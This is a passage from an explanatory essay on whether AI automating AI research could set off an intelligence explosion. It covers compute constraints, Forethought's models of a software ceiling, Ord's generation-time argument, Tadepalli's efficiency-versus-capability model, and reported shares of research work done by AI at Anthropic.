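The result reverses if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. These models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as compute became cheaper. The estimate of σ is then about zero, meaning that adding researchers does not help without more experiments. More efficient software does not remove this obstacle, because it reduces the cost of experiments and of the largest training runs by the same proportion, and developers use the savings to train more powerful models.

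The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the estimate of zero, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of compute. Researchers could fix mistakes before running an experiment, stop it once the answer is clear, and work on methods that need little compute. They could also rely on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. But predicting how a known design will perform at a larger scale may be easier than finding out whether a new design will work at that scale.

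Interviews also suggest that compute is a weaker constraint than the estimate of zero implies. AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If useful research effort fell in proportion to compute, progress would slow much more than that, unless researchers already duplicate much of one another's work. The researchers were guessing about a situation they had not experienced.

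Ho and Whitfill call for experiments because labor and compute grew together, so company records cannot separate their effects. A company could, for example, give similar research teams very different amounts of compute and compare how much each team improved the same model. This would measure the trade-off between labor and compute at today's scale, although a workforce of millions of AI researchers might use compute differently.

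### Limits on how far an explosion could go

The basic equation has no ceiling, so any r above 1 leads to infinite efficiency. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds a limit by making r fall by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the best possible software. Progress speeds up until r falls below 1 and then slows down.

Forethought estimates how far away the limit is by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and the first AI to automate AI research might need 10²⁸ in training. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement, give or take a factor of 100, before AI learns as efficiently as people. Human learning is also unlikely to be the best possible, because people spend only a few hours a day learning anything relevant to their work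 and each brain has to learn for itself. Forethought guesses that these and other weaknesses leave room for a further improvement of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times, or 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times in total.

Forethought's central estimates are that r is 1.2 when AI takes over the research, and that software could then become 10¹¹ times as efficient before reaching its limit. Since r falls steadily to zero, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings in efficiency. Progress would speed up until software was about 70 times as efficient, then slow down. If r began at 2.4, progress would speed up for more than half of the doublings. How long the acceleration lasts therefore depends on both the starting value of r and the distance to the limit.

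The other important number is how much faster progress becomes as soon as AI takes over AI research. Forethought uses a range from two to 32 times, with a middle value of eight, based partly on a survey of five researchers whose estimates for AI progress as a whole ranged from two to 20 times. Simulations that draw from all these ranges give about a 60% chance that the explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace of AI progress as a whole, about half of which came from additional compute.

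Forethought warns readers not to put much faith in its exact figures, and its estimate of how far AI software is from its limit is the most speculative. Chess forecasters set the ceiling too low even though they could compare engines with an exact definition of perfect play, and nobody has a comparable definition of the best possible AI software.

Even without a ceiling, growth may never become infinite. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that AI improves in separate rounds, because developers have to design, train and deploy a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Infinite growth by a finite date requires infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation time must shrink toward zero quickly enough. Rounds of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, halving each time, would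 all fit into two years. But if the rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and continue as 12 months divided by the round number, the total time has no limit.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to almost nothing. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times more efficient, they could finish a run in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. But this can continue only until something else, such as testing, takes up most of the time between generations.

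If each generation of AI takes a fixed time to develop, ability cannot become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow very fast. Suppose an AI's ability score starts at 2 and is squared every three months. It reaches 65,536 within a year, yet remains finite on every later date. Ord's argument is therefore more relevant to the mathematics of an intelligence explosion than to preparing for one.

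### Better AI researchers as well as more of them

The Stockfish study measures efficiency, so applying it to AI assumes that all progress amounts to running more copies of the same researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks, all of which contribute to progress. It distinguishes gains in efficiency, which let AI do more work with the same compute on tasks it has already mastered, from gains in capability, which increase the share of tasks it can do.

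An intelligence explosion on fixed compute requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, enormous numbers of AIs are held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own r, and both values have to be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency from published measurements of AI software. The main evidence on the returns for capability is METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months.

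| Kind of improvement | Central estimate of returns | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but an explosion occurs in only 49% of the simulations. In the rest, efficiency usually improves too slowly. Estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of these rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

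This makes the chess estimate more relevant. Rapid progress in what AI can do does not make up for slow progress in efficiency, which is what the Stockfish record measures. Its r of 0.83 is well within Tadepalli's range. If the returns for AI were that low, fast progress in capability would not be enough for an explosion. The 49% figure is not an overall forecast, because Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of compute for either would make an explosion less likely.

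### How much AI speeds up AI research so far

AI already does a large share of the work at leading companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

These figures do not give the speedup directly. If the 26% had once taken 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, and AI gave no other help, research would go at most 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher because AI also helps with tasks that people still supervise closely, or lower if AI's share includes extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

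There are a few direct examples of AI making AI development more efficient. Whitfill and Wu report that DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. This is recursive improvement in Good's sense, since agents like AlphaEvolve run on language models, but a 1% gain does little to speed up the search for the next improvement.

Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic did not settle the question. To estimate r for AI research, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report these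 figures. The best estimate of r comes from chess because Stockfish's developers publish their test results for anyone to use.
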